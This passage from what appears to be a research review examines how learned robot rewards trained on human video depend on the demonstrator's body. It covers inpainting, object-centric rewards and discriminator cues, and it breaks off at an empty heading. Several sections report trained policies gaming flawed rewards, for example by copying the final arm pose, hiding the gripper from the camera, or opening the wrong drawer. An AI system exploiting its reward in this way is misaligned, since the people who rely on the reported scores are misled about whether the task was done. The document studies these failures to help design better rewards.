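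Finally, they applied a reward trained on simulated expert videos to recordings of a real robot arm reaching for a target. The learned reward rose and fell with the true reward, but they did not train a policy on it. None of the experiments involved human demonstrators, and a thicker body is a small change compared with replacing a hand with a gripper.

### Evidence from policies

The clearest comparison of inpainting quality comes from policy learning. *Phantom* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) estimates the pose of a person's hand in each frame, inpaints the arm and draws a computer-generated robot in its place. The hand's pose also supplies the robot's actions, so the policy can copy the edited videos directly. When the real robot acts, the system draws the same computer-generated robot over it so that the images match those in the edited videos.

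On a sweeping task in a room that was not in the training videos, the policy succeeded 84% of the time with high-quality inpainting, 76% with a crude method that left visible marks, and 60% when a plain mask covered the arm. Lepert and colleagues suggest that the crude marks varied enough for the policy to learn to ignore them. The plain mask appeared only in training, which created a new mismatch between the training images and the robot's own. Another version added a hand-shaped mask to the robot's images too, and it reached 76% in the same room. Consistency between training and use may therefore matter about as much as a realistic background.

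Masking the arm and drawing a red line along it gave 0% on every task in the original scene, as did using the unedited videos. This is consistent with the small gain from Chang and colleagues' green dot, because a policy has to produce precise movements from the image, while a progress predictor only has to put frames in order.

In *Masquerade* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025), training on roughly edited everyday kitchen videos improved policies, even though the inserted robot sometimes covered objects that should have been in front of it. Such errors may matter more when learning rewards, because reinforcement learning can exploit smudges that happen to resemble success.

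### What stays in the video after editing

Inpainting can leave a blurred patch in the shape of the agent it removed. A network may still be able to identify the body and follow its position from these patches, which are hand-shaped in human footage and gripper-shaped in robot footage. Erasing the agent more thoroughly from one domain than the other creates a similar cue.

Drawing a new body also requires deciding what is in front of what. When a hand wraps around a cup, some fingers pass behind it, but a simple overlay puts all of them in front and may hide the cup. Phantom uses a depth camera to determine the order. DexStitch estimates which fingers touch the object and assumes that the thumb is in front and the other touching fingers are behind. A wrong guess can make a secure grasp look like a miss, or the reverse.

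Even if the demonstrator's body is removed or repainted perfectly, the video still shows the object moving the way a human moved it. Suppose a hand carries a cup at a steady 4 pixels per frame, and a gripper carries it along the same path at 1 pixel per frame. The movement term in Learning by Watching then penalises the cup's keypoint by 3 pixels at every step, although the gripper is doing the task correctly. XIPER's likelihood can have the same bias, because its model learns to predict the next frame at the expert's pace. Rewards that track the object directly avoid painting errors, but they can also penalise a robot for moving the object at a different speed.

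Removing or repainting the demonstrator's body also leaves the person's route unchanged. Lepert and colleagues note that Phantom only works when the robot can follow the person's strategy, and that the same object may move differently because fingertips and grippers have different surfaces. Generating a whole new robot video doesn't necessarily solve this. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises simple overlays as unrealistic and generates the video from separate codes for the task and the body. But the task code includes the recorded path of the human hand, so a reward that compares the learner with such a video frame by frame may still penalise a detour the robot needs to make, even if the generated gripper looks convincing.

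## Can a reward look only at the objects?

A designer can compute a reward from the objects alone. The demonstrator's body can still affect the result, because it hides objects from the camera, limits where they can go, and is sometimes part of the goal.

The editing methods in the last section try to produce an image without the body. An object-based method instead estimates the state of the objects from the observation, written ŵ(o), and computes

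r(o) = f( ŵ(o) ).

If the estimate is always correct, the reward is the same for every body, and nobody has to match hand videos with gripper videos. The reward is also the same for every camera if the estimate uses coordinates fixed to the scene, such as the cup's height above the table in centimetres.

The simplest signal is the change between the first and last scenes, such as a cup moving from the table to the shelf. A stricter reward compares the object's whole path with its path in the human video. Other rewards measure relations between objects, such as the distance from the cup to the shelf, or check whether the object moves as a model predicts it would in a person's hands.

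### Following the demonstrated path

A pose is an object's position and orientation. Let x_t be the cup's position at time t and x̂_t its position in the reference motion, and let θ_t be the angle between its orientation and the reference orientation. A typical pose-tracking reward is

r_t = exp( −α‖x_t − x̂_t‖ ) + exp( −βθ_t ).

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (Hong and Zhang, 2026) uses this form as one part of its reward, with α = β = 1.

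Suppose that at one step the human's cup is upright and 20 cm above the table. The gripper has lifted its cup straight up by only 15 cm and tilted it by 10 degrees, or 0.175 radians. With distances in metres and α = β = 1, the reward is e^−0.05 + e^−0.175 = 0.95 + 0.84 = 1.79. If the gripper had left the cup upright on the table, the reward would have been e^−0.20 + 1 = 1.82, so the robot would do slightly better by not lifting the cup at all. With α = 10, the lifted cup gets 1.45 and the untouched one 1.14. Both versions ignore the body, but only the second favours progress at this step. (Hong and Zhang's full reward also includes a large bonus for success, which can outweigh such errors.)

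Hong and Zhang get the reference motion from a network trained on recordings that include measured 3D poses of hands and objects. The network predicts how both should move from a new starting position. Patel, Wang and colleagues recover the motion from ordinary video in *Learning to Imitate Object Interactions from Internet Videos* (2022). Given a 3D model of the object, their method finds the pose that best fits the object's outline and estimated depth in each frame, then smooths the result over time. They applied it to 100 YouTube clips. Human2Sim2Robot and X-Sim, both from 2025, also turn object poses from human video into rewards for training in simulation. Simulation suits these rewards because it provides the exact pose of the robot's object, so tracking errors can come only from the human video.

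Patel and colleagues trained a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper to reproduce the recovered motions, using a separate policy for each video. The success rate was 79.3% with the complete reward and zero when the reward no longer compared orientations.

Their system also deals with part of the speed problem. It moves the target to the next pose in the video only after the robot reaches the current one, so a slow robot doesn't fall behind. But the reward still depends on the human's pace, because it also compares the object's velocity with its velocity in the video. Removing that comparison reduced success to 46.6%.

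### Tracking points on the object

Fitting a pose requires a 3D model of the object, but HuDOR, from *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2024), needs only points that a tracker can follow. It trains a four-fingered robot hand from one video of a person doing the task in the robot's own workspace.

A segmentation model finds the object from a short description such as "orange bread", and a point tracker follows a set of points on it through the video. HuDOR averages their positions in each frame to get a centre c_t, and computes how far the centre has moved since the first frame, δ_t = c_t − c₁. The reward is

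r_t = −‖δ_t(robot) − δ_t(human)‖.

If the human's cup has moved 80 pixels up and the robot's has moved 60 pixels up and 15 to the right, the reward is −√(20² + 15²) = −25.

The average is needed because the tracker chooses its points separately in each video. Point 7 may lie on the cup's rim in one video and on its handle in the other. Guzey and colleagues tried matching the points themselves with optimal transport and got inconsistent rewards.

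However, averaging also hides rotation, so a cup that turns about its own centre has δ = 0 throughout. Guzey and colleagues therefore added a rotation measure for opening a music box. It is the average cross product of each point's current and original offsets from the centre. The measure is proportional to sin θ for a rigid turn by an angle θ in the image plane, so it works for small turns but returns to zero after half a turn. It therefore could not distinguish an upright cup from an upside-down one.

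The robot starts by replaying the person's fingertip positions, which a virtual-reality headset records, and then learns corrections for up to an hour. In 10 trials of each task, it picked up bread 8 times, slid and picked up a thin card 7 times, and opened the music box 6 times. The best policy that only copied human demonstrations used 30 of them and succeeded 3, 0 and 0 times on the same tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only HuDOR's policy practised on the robot.

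In a more direct test, Guzey and colleagues kept the robot's practice the same but replaced the object reward with one that compares image features by optimal transport. The image-based reward worked about as well as HuDOR for sliding a sheet of paper, which filled much of the image, but failed on the music box, where the camera was close and the difference between the human and robot hands dominated the image. They report that the object reward led to 2.1 times better performance than common rewards on three of the tasks.

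HuDOR's reward ignores the hand's appearance, but it depends on the camera because it measures displacement in pixels. The same lift covers more pixels when the camera is closer, so the human and robot videos need to share a viewpoint.

### Relations between objects

Following a path penalises a robot that takes another route. GraphIRL, from Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, instead learns a measure of progress from the arrangement of the objects. A detector draws a box around each object, and the system describes object i by a vector o_i that contains the corners of its box and its distances to the other objects. The embedding of a frame with m objects is

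z = (1/m) Σ_i φ_agg( φ_s(o_i) + Σ_j φ_in(o_i, o_j) )

where the three φ's are small neural networks. φ_s processes each object alone, φ_in processes each pair, and φ_agg combines the results. The training by temporal cycle-consistency and the distance-to-goal reward then follow XIRL, with boxes in place of pixels.

GraphIRL's network receives no colour or texture information, which should help when the videos and the robot's scene look different. On X-MAGICAL, Kumar and colleagues trained rewards in the standard scenes, then randomised the blocks' colours, shapes and sizes for policy learning on a held-out body. The gripper succeeded 58% of the time with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, while the long stick succeeded 99% of the time with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL. The two methods performed about equally when the scenes looked alike.

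They also trained rewards on real videos of people, used them to train policies in simulation, and ran those policies on a real arm. The table gives success rates over 15 trials.

| Task | Human videos | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a disc | 256 | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Push a cube | 198 | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Put a peg in a box | 162 | 6% | 60% | 53% |

GraphIRL and the hand-written reward differ by only one or two trials, so these results don't show which is better. GraphIRL's advantage over XIRL is much larger, but during policy training GraphIRL got its boxes from the simulator's true object positions, while XIRL was applied to simulated images after learning from real ones. So the comparison doesn't show how well GraphIRL would work with an imperfect detector on images of the robot.

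GraphIRL also takes the body into account. Its detector finds hands as well as objects, and its graph includes the agent. In the reaching task, the robot succeeds by bringing the end of its own arm to the disc, so a reward that left out the arm couldn't measure progress. GraphIRL removes the agent's appearance but keeps its position and the size of its bounding box.

### Removing the robot from the graph

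Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, go further and delete the robot from the graph. Their system sets the robot's features to zero and removes its connections before the network processes the scene. It then averages the remaining objects with the weights

w_i = ( 1 + (α − 1) · active_i )( 1 − robot_i )

where robot_i is 1 for the robot and 0 for anything else. An object becomes active once it has moved noticeably and stays active for the rest of the trial. With α = 2, as in the experiments, a cup that has moved counts twice as much as the shelf, and the gripper counts for nothing.

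To test whether this helped, Protopapa and colleagues divided the average total reward of successful runs by that of failed runs, on a task where a robot puts two shoes in a box. All the rewards are negative, so a good reward function gives successes a total closer to zero, which makes the ratio low. A ratio of 1 means the reward function doesn't separate successes from failures on average, and a ratio above 1 means failures score better.

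| Reward | Original scene | Changed colours | Noisy object boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GORDON, robot removed | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.583 |
| GORDON, robot included | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| GraphIRL, robot removed | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| GraphIRL, robot included | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.785 |
| XIRL | 0.898 | 1.759 | – |

Removing the robot helped GORDON but hurt GraphIRL. The robot's position probably carries some information about progress, so a reward that leaves it out needs a good enough description of the objects to compensate. GORDON's training also requires that the object boxes can be reconstructed from the embedding. When GORDON was trained with cycle-consistency alone, its ratio rose from 0.629 to 0.798.

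On two short tasks in a 3D simulator, policies trained on GORDON's reward succeeded 92.5% and 98.8% of the time, while XIRL and GraphIRL stayed below 4% on both. All the methods had 25 demonstrations per task. GORDON's reward combines the distance to the goal with a bonus when a classifier recognises completion, and the bonus may explain much of the gap. In the shoe task, a policy trained with the bonus placed the first shoe 98.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without it. Neither part of the reward depends on the robot, so an object-only signal was enough for placing the first shoe once it could recognise completion precisely.

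GORDON averaged 74.4% on four longer tasks, where both baselines scored zero. Unlike the baselines, it also divided each of these longer tasks into stages wherever the learned reward rose sharply and trained a separate policy for each stage.

These results don't test transfer between bodies. People recorded the demonstrations by operating the same simulated robot by remote control, and Protopapa and colleagues state that they mask the robot to make the reward follow the objects, not for cross-embodiment transfer. The simulator labelled the robot and every object. If the labels are right, a new body can't directly affect the masked representation, but nobody has yet measured what happens when a detector mistakes part of a hand for an object.

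### Predicting how the object should move

A reward can also measure progress one movement at a time. Verghese and Atkeson train a model on first-person videos of people doing the task. The model predicts where points on the object will be in the next frame, given the points' positions, the current and previous frames, and the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Training subtracts the background's average movement, because the head-mounted camera moves too.

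When the robot makes an attempt, the reward compares the predicted movement of each point, Δp̂, with its observed movement, Δp:

s = max( 0, (Δp̂ · Δp) / (‖Δp̂‖ ‖Δp‖) ).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. If the model predicts that the cup will rise, a point that moves straight up scores 1, one that moves at 60 degrees to the prediction scores 0.5, and one that moves sideways or down scores 0. The reward combines these scores over all the points.

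The cosine depends on direction but not distance, so a gripper that carries the cup at a quarter of the human's speed can still get the full score at every step. Rewards based on edited video can penalize this difference in speed. However, because each step added reward and success ended the trial, the robot learned to keep moving the object without finishing. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward, which made finishing early better than continuing.

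The motion reward raised success rates in the real-robot practice test from 40 to 45% at the start to 77% at opening a microwave, 73% at folding a cloth and 57% at wiping a counter. The image-based VIP reward lowered success on all three tasks in the same test. When the gripper missed the microwave's handle, the motion reward was zero because the door hadn't moved.

An ablation supports the focus on objects. When Verghese and Atkeson trained the model to predict the motion of every point in the scene, its reward became much noisier, and a simulated robot learned more slowly. In the same simulated task, RoboReward's single grade for a whole attempt was more useful than a bare success signal but less useful than the motion reward.

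This design does not guarantee that the reward is independent of the body. The score uses only points on the object, but the prediction uses the whole image, which contains a hand during training and a gripper afterwards. An unfamiliar gripper could therefore change the predicted direction and so the reward. The elapsed fraction also partly reflects the human's timing. If a person has usually grasped the cup a third of the way through, the model may predict a lift at that point while a slower robot is still turning the handle towards itself.

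### How a hand changes the measured path

An object-based reward depends on an estimate of the objects, and the estimate has an error that can depend on the body:

ŵ(o) = w + ε(b, w, v).

If ε differs between a hand and a gripper, the reward differs too, even though b does not appear in f. Suppose a tracker follows points spread evenly across a cup 8 cm wide, and a hand covers the left half. If the tracker drops the hidden points, the average position jumps 2 cm to the right while the cup stays still. A narrow gripper that covers almost nothing causes no such jump. HuDOR's tracker estimates the positions of hidden points, but those estimates can also be wrong.

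Patel and colleagues list severe occlusion between hand and object, poor object outlines, and a wrong 3D model among the causes of failed reconstructions. On laboratory videos with known poses, replacing the predicted outlines with the true ones lowered the object error by 28%.

They also found that fitting the hand and object together lowered the object error by 11% compared with fitting them separately. The joint method pulls the fingertips and the object's surface together, which makes sense when the person is holding something. But if the hand passes close to the cup without touching it, the same correction could make the cup appear to be in the hand. A reward computed only from the objects can therefore still contain errors caused by fitting the hand.

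GORDON's noise test doesn't cover these problems. Protopapa and colleagues moved the boxes by random amounts of about 1 cm in each direction, independently in every frame, so the errors tend to cancel out over a trial. An error caused by a grasp lasts as long as the grasp and always occurs at the same stage of the task.

### Paths that the robot cannot follow

A robot may be unable to move its cup the way a human did, even if the human's cup was tracked perfectly. For example, a person may turn the cup in mid-air with their fingers, while a two-finger gripper has to put it down and grasp it again.

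Suppose the reward at each step is the negative distance, in metres, between the robot's cup and the human's cup. The human's cup is already on the shelf, and the trial has 50 steps left. The robot can hold its cup 5 cm from the shelf, at an angle that makes placing it impossible, for a total reward of −50 × 0.05 = −2.5. Or it can set the cup on a ledge 30 cm away for 10 steps, change its grip and then put the cup on the shelf. Ignoring the time spent moving, the total is then −10 × 0.30 = −3, so the robot earns more by never finishing. With 100 steps left, the first option earns −5 and the second still earns −3, so finishing is better. When the robot can't follow the path of the human's cup, the best policy can therefore depend on something as arbitrary as the length of the trial.

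Patel and colleagues solve the timing problem by advancing the target only when the robot catches up, but this can make an impossible pose more damaging. If the gripper cannot get close enough to one of the poses, the target never advances and the rest of the video goes unused.

Guzey and colleagues found that their method worked better on the music-box task when they computed the reward from only the last five frames of the attempt. Scoring only the end lets the robot take any route to the final position but gives it no guidance along the way. GraphIRL and GORDON compromise by measuring the distance to a goal at every step, as XIRL does, without prescribing a path.

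### Before the robot touches anything

Like a reward computed from video with the arm erased, an object-only reward doesn't change while the gripper approaches the cup, so early exploration has little to guide it. Designers often add a reward for reaching or touching the object, but this makes the total reward depend on the robot's body again.

Patel and colleagues call their approach "morphology-agnostic" because it imitates only the object's trajectory. In the phase before the trajectory begins, however, each of the gripper's two fingers earns

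1 / ( 0.04 + distance to the object ).

With distances in metres, the reward per step before weighting is about 2.9 for a finger 30 cm away and 20 for one 1 cm away. Someone adapting this to a five-fingered hand would have to decide which fingers count. A robot can also collect the reward by hovering beside the cup, unless lifting it brings a larger reward. Rewarding each reduction in distance instead would avoid that. Ignoring the discount, those rewards add up to the total reduction over the trial, so hovering would add nothing.

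The reward used by Hong and Zhang relies more on the body. Besides the pose-tracking terms, it rewards the robot for following a reference hand motion and adds a bonus when the thumb and at least one other finger touch the object. The hand-following part can contribute up to 2.1 per step and the object-following part up to 2. In grasping tests, removing the object-following part made learning much slower, and removing the contact reward made training unstable and lowered success.

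Hong and Zhang's policies grasped objects in 77% of real-world trials with the full reward, compared with 30% when a simple reaching reward replaced the two motion-following terms. They also report consistent performance on three different robot hands with the same reward weights, though each hand needed its own conversion of the human hand motion and its own reinforcement learning. Because the reward included that converted motion, the results support a combined hand-and-object reward but don't show how well the object terms would transfer alone.

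The other systems keep reaching terms out of the reward by putting knowledge of the body elsewhere. HuDOR starts from the person's fingertip positions, and a designer chooses which fingers may explore. For sliding the card, only the thumb could explore, and only in two directions. Verghese and Atkeson's robot starts from demonstrations on the same arm. GORDON uses a motion planner to position the arm before each new stage. These additions don't make the rewards less transferable, but a new robot needs its own version of each.

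### When the objects are not the whole goal

A reward computed only from the objects misses requirements on the robot's body, such as gripping gently or keeping its elbow away from people. Better tracking and more demonstrations can't change this, because two robots that move the objects in the same way get the same reward, even if one is less careful.

This is a serious objection because the human video often contains that information. When a person reaches around a colleague, the video shows that the arm should stay clear, but an object-only reward ignores this. Guzey and colleagues describe their example task as "gently opening a music box", but their reward uses only the motion of points on the box. A robot that forced the lid along the same path would score just as well. Tian and colleagues designed a task in which the agent itself had to stay out of a forbidden area, and no reward based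 only on the blocks could express that requirement.

Some of these failures eventually show in the objects. A paper cup changes shape when a robot crushes it, and a system can treat a bystander as one more object that should not move. But these changes appear only after the harm, and a near miss causes none. Measuring the distance between the arm and the bystander requires the robot's position, which GORDON deletes.

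The natural reply is to keep the object reward and add the missing requirement as a separate cost:

r = f( ŵ(o) ) − λ c(b, w)

where c might be the grip force above a limit, or 1 whenever the arm comes too close to someone. This has a real advantage over a reward that mixes everything together, because the designer can inspect each part and change the second for a new robot without relearning the first.

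Hong and Zhang tried something similar by placing an obstacle between the robot and the object. Their reward included a penalty of 20 for any contact between the robot and the obstacle and a bonus of 15 for success. On real robots, their method grasped the object without a collision in 63% of trials, compared with 53% for the version with only a reaching reward. Adding the penalty was therefore workable, but more than a third of trials still failed, and the results don't separate collisions from failed grasps.

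The extra term, a penalty for contact with the obstacle, was not learned from the human data, so someone had to know in advance that such contact mattered. The system also needed the obstacle's exact shape and a simulator that reported every contact. Hong and Zhang had to switch off the rewards for following the reference motion wherever the reference hand would have passed through the obstacle, because imitation and safety required different movements there.

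Choosing the weight λ is also difficult, because a penalty discourages contact without ruling it out. If brushing against the obstacle saves enough time or makes success likely enough, the policy with the highest reward will still touch it. Raising λ makes this rarer but can also teach the robot to stay away from the cup altogether. For a limit that must never be broken, such as the force a robot may apply to a person, a controller that stops the arm is safer than a reward penalty.

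A limit on grip force also needs a sensor on the robot, and both the sensor and the right limit depend on the body. Ten newtons spread over a soft palm may leave a paper cup intact, while the same force through two narrow metal fingertips may crush it.

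## Where do body-specific cues still enter the reward?

A learned reward can depend on a body-specific cue whenever that cue helped predict the labels in the training data. The cue does the most harm when the robot can change it without doing the task. For example, a robot can't change the color of its gripper, but it can hold the gripper beside the cup, wait, or put its arm in front of the camera. If any of these raises the reward, training will tend to produce it.

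### How the body affects the score

Appearance affects the reward when hands and grippers have different labels in the training data, or when the data contains only one of them. The error may be a constant offset, such as a lower score for every image that contains metal. In a trial of fixed length, a constant offset doesn't change which policy is best, but it matters if success ends the trial early or if a program compares the score with a fixed threshold. The robot can also control how much of its gripper is in view, so it may raise its score by moving the gripper out of the frame.

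The distance between hand and object predicts success because people reach for things before they move them. Some designers reward closeness deliberately. The reward in *DexVIP* (2022), which trains a robot hand to grasp, penalises distance from the parts of the object that are suitable for grasping and, after contact, joint angles that differ from a human hand's. A separate reward for holding the object clear of the table makes hovering beside it less attractive. *Learning Object Manipulation Skills via Approximate State Estimation from Real Videos* (2020) compares the hand's position and direction, as well as the object's motion, with those in the video. When a network learns the distance cue from video, however, the cue is mixed into a single score, so a designer can't simply inspect or reduce it.

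A robot's pace enters the reward through labels based on time. A reward based on the time remaining gives a slower body a lower score for the same cup position. If the reward rises with elapsed time, a robot can earn it by moving plausibly until the trial ends. Liang and colleagues examined executions that lost progress or ended incomplete. On most of these, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

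The demonstrator's strategy enters the reward through the scenes between start and finish. A gripper may have to back away from a cup before grasping it again, and backing away takes the gripper further from the goal image. Liang and colleagues note that a reward based on distance to a goal can treat this retreat as lost progress. The robot then earns more reward by skipping the second grasp, even if the cup is likely to slip later.

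Occlusion can become a cue because a hand that grasps a cup also hides much of it, so a network may learn that a half-hidden cup means a grasp. A robot with a thin gripper hides less of the cup, so its real grasps may score lower than a hand's, and it could raise its score by holding its arm between the cup and the camera. Erasing the arm from the image doesn't reliably prevent this, since learned masks can leave part of a robot visible or remove an object with it, as *Cloak* (2026) points out.

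### When one body succeeds more often in the data

A reward can also depend on the body because one body succeeded more often in the training clips. Suppose 90% of the human clips and 40% of the robot clips end in success. If the edge of the shelf hides the cup in the final frame, the image shows the body but not the outcome. A calibrated classifier, whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, outputs 0.9 for a human and 0.4 for a robot. These are the best possible predictions for this dataset, so adding more clips with the same success rates won't remove the gap.

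Bayes' rule shows how the body's record combines with the visual evidence:

odds of success = (evidence ratio) × (odds of success for that body)

For a given body, the evidence ratio is how many times more likely the image is after a success than after a failure. The odds of success before seeing the image are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the human and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for the robot. The table gives the classifier's output for three images.

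| Evidence ratio | Human | Robot | Either body, after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.990 |

The gap in probability is largest when the image is ambiguous. The gap is about 2.6 in every row when measured in log-odds, which adversarial methods often use as the reward.

The robot can exploit the gap by hiding which body it has. Suppose there are equal numbers of human and robot clips, and each body leaves the frame equally often regardless of the outcome. An image that shows no body and gives no other clue to the outcome then gets the average score, 0.65. The robot can therefore raise its score from 0.40 to 0.65 by moving its gripper out of view, without affecting the cup.

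Balancing the outcomes within each body removes this gap. With 1,000 clips of each body, the designer gives each of the 900 human successes a weight of 0.56 and each of the 100 human failures a weight of 5. Each of the 400 robot successes gets 1.25, and each of the 600 robot failures gets 0.83. Successes and failures then have equal total weight within each body, so the uninformative image scores 0.5 for both. However, the 100 human failures now make up half of the weighted human data, so any peculiarity they share has a large influence.

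Balancing doesn't remove the other cues, because they act through the evidence ratio. Suppose the gripper has moved away from the shelf by the end of 80% of successful robot clips and 20% of failed ones. When the cup is out of sight, the balanced classifier gives 0.8 to an image of a retracted gripper and 0.2 to an image of a gripper still at the shelf, so the robot can raise its score just by retracting the gripper.

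In large robot datasets, a robot's body may correlate with whether it succeeds. The training set for *RoboReward* combines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of mostly successful demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot, with evaluation runs from RoboArena. The RoboArena runs include natural failures, but Liang and colleagues note that they all use one type of robot setup. *RoboReward* also pairs successful videos with wrong instructions and cuts others short, which gives other robots some low scores and weakens the correlation. The possible effect on the reward is inferred from how the dataset was built, not measured.

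### Finding a cue is different from showing that it matters

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a cue from a frozen embedding. Its accuracy doesn't measure how much the reward depends on that cue. For example, let the embedding be two numbers, (p, s), where p is task progress and s is 1 for a hand and −1 for a gripper. A probe can identify the body perfectly whether the reward is r = p or r = p + 0.3s, but swapping the body at the same progress leaves the first reward unchanged and changes the second by 0.6.

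An intervention test changes one cue, keeps everything else fixed and measures the reward. For a change of body from b to b′, a useful measure is

L = |r(g(b′, w, v)) − r(g(b, w, v))| / |r(g(b, w_done, v)) − r(g(b, w_start, v))|.

L is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it changes the reward as much as completing the task does. The denominator matters because even a small absolute change can be serious for a reward that barely responds to the task.

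A simulator can perform the swap by rendering the same cup from the same camera with a different body. *ENACT* (2025) does part of this by rendering a robot's gripper in white, in a human skin colour, or in a random colour in each frame, to look for biases in vision-language models. Those models predicted actions and their effects rather than giving rewards, and recolouring tests only appearance. A full swap would replace the gripper with a hand in a pose that is possible with the cup in the same position.

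Another test varies the gripper's pose while the object stays fixed. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, the designer renders the cup on the shelf with the gripper touching it, 10 cm away from it, or out of view. The designer then renders the same gripper poses with the cup still on the table, to check whether the arm's pose can affect the reward more than the cup's position does. If the reward is higher with the arm at the shelf and the cup on the table than with the cup on the shelf and the arm elsewhere, the robot can increase its reward by copying the final arm pose without moving the cup.

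In the third test, the robot makes the right motion, but the motion doesn't have its intended effect. Liang and colleagues collected real examples, such as a robot wiping a table with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. They compared the final scores of these failures, and of failures that broke another part of the instruction, with the median score of completed executions of the same task. At least half of the failures reached that median under TOPReward and the models VLAC-8B and VLAC-Cut, but few did under Robometer, the reward model that AnyviewMeter extends.

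Image editing can produce closer comparisons than natural failures. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) edits images so that the gripper is empty or holds the wrong object, while the robot's pose and the stage of the movement stay the same. It uses the edited images as negative training examples, but they also suit this test. A model might respond to traces of the editing, so a fair test should include images that went through the same process without a change to the object.

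### A discriminator can rely on irrelevant scenery

Changing the training conditions can also reveal what a reward depends on. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) did this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* with discriminators for simulated robot arms. People demonstrated each task 100 times by remotely controlling the same kind of arm that later learned it.

Early in training, the discriminator can distinguish the expert from the learner by whether the block rises. As the learner improves, this difference disappears, and the discriminator can best tell them apart by irrelevant differences. Żołna and colleagues added two blocks that had nothing to do with lifting the target block. The discriminator memorised their starting positions in the 100 demonstrations. It then classified those demonstrations almost perfectly, but labelled 25 new expert demonstrations as the learner's.

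To test whether this affected learning, they started the learner's training episodes with block positions from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer revealed who was acting. The learner did much better, even though the evaluation still used ordinary starting positions.

The TRAIL method trains the discriminator to fail on frames that should contain no evidence about the task, such as the first ten frames of each episode. If the discriminator identifies at least half of those frames correctly, TRAIL reverses its training objective on them. With the two extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for a standard discriminator that also used early stopping. Without the blocks, TRAIL scored about 155 and the standard discriminator about 165. TRAIL also needed random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness. Without those changes, its score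 with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

TRAIL also succeeded when the expert's gripper was dark and the learner's was light, a change that hurt the standard discriminator. This difference is evidence that appearance can leak into the reward, but not evidence of transfer between bodies, because the arm and its dynamics stayed the same. Żołna and colleagues report that, in their tasks, the domain confusion method of Stadie and colleagues did not adequately prevent the discriminator from relying on such irrelevant cues.

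### Good rankings can still reward the wrong behaviour

General-purpose reward models can also give high scores to behaviour that people reject. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three such models with human evaluations of real robot runs from RoboArena. The models ranked 72 to 77% of pairs of runs in the same order as the human evaluators on picking and placing, but only 52 to 62% on tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In a separate recording, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, but the predicted rewards kept rising.

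Tian and colleagues found errors that a robot could exploit, but they didn't train a policy on these rewards to see whether it would exploit them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. The share of attempts that succeeded rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

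On a real Franka arm, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. That rate rose to 24.2% after simulated training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Success also rose with Robometer, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a designer who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement.

Robometer's overall accuracy also obscured the problem. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

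Luo and colleagues explain the training result with a standard formula for a policy that maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its initial behaviour:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp( r(τ)/β )

Here τ is an execution, π₀(τ) is its probability under the initial policy, and a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the initial one. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all executions, so it can become more common even if success scores higher.

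A rough calculation with their figures shows the effect. The last column assumes that β = 0.5 and that every execution receives the average reward for its outcome.

| Outcome | Average reward | Share before training | Calculated share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

The same reasoning applies to body cues. Suppose a reward always gives a higher score to a cup on the shelf than to an empty gripper in the right final pose. If most early attempts achieve neither and score lower than both, optimisation can make both outcomes more common. Luo and colleagues didn't test this case.

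Accuracy on recordings is still useful. In simple simulated tasks, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained with that model. But *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes three benchmark tasks where rewards learned from many preferences had high test accuracy and still produced poor policies.

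### Which cases involve a change of body?

The clearest cases of exploitation across embodiments come from rewards trained on human video.

| Study | Change of body | Policy trained on the reward? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alakuijala and colleagues | Humans to a simulated arm | Yes | The arm matched its pose in the goal image and ignored the puck |
| Verghese and Atkeson | Humans to a real Franka arm | Yes | The arm moved to its final position and left the cloth unfolded |
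| Żołna and colleagues | None | Yes | Irrelevant blocks and gripper colour affected learning |
| Luo and colleagues | Not tested | Yes | The robot more often opened the wrong drawer |
| Tian and colleagues | Not tested | No | Reward models gave high scores to runs that people rejected |

Even the first two studies don't show that the change of body caused the exploitation. In both, the robot gained reward from its arm's position, and a reward trained on videos of the same robot might have had the same flaw. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train the same type of reward on each body and let the same robot optimise both. XIRL's collapse on mixed-quality data is also ambiguous. Mattson and colleagues used a held-out body, but the collapse probably came from aligning failed videos with successful ones.

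### Defences against exploitation

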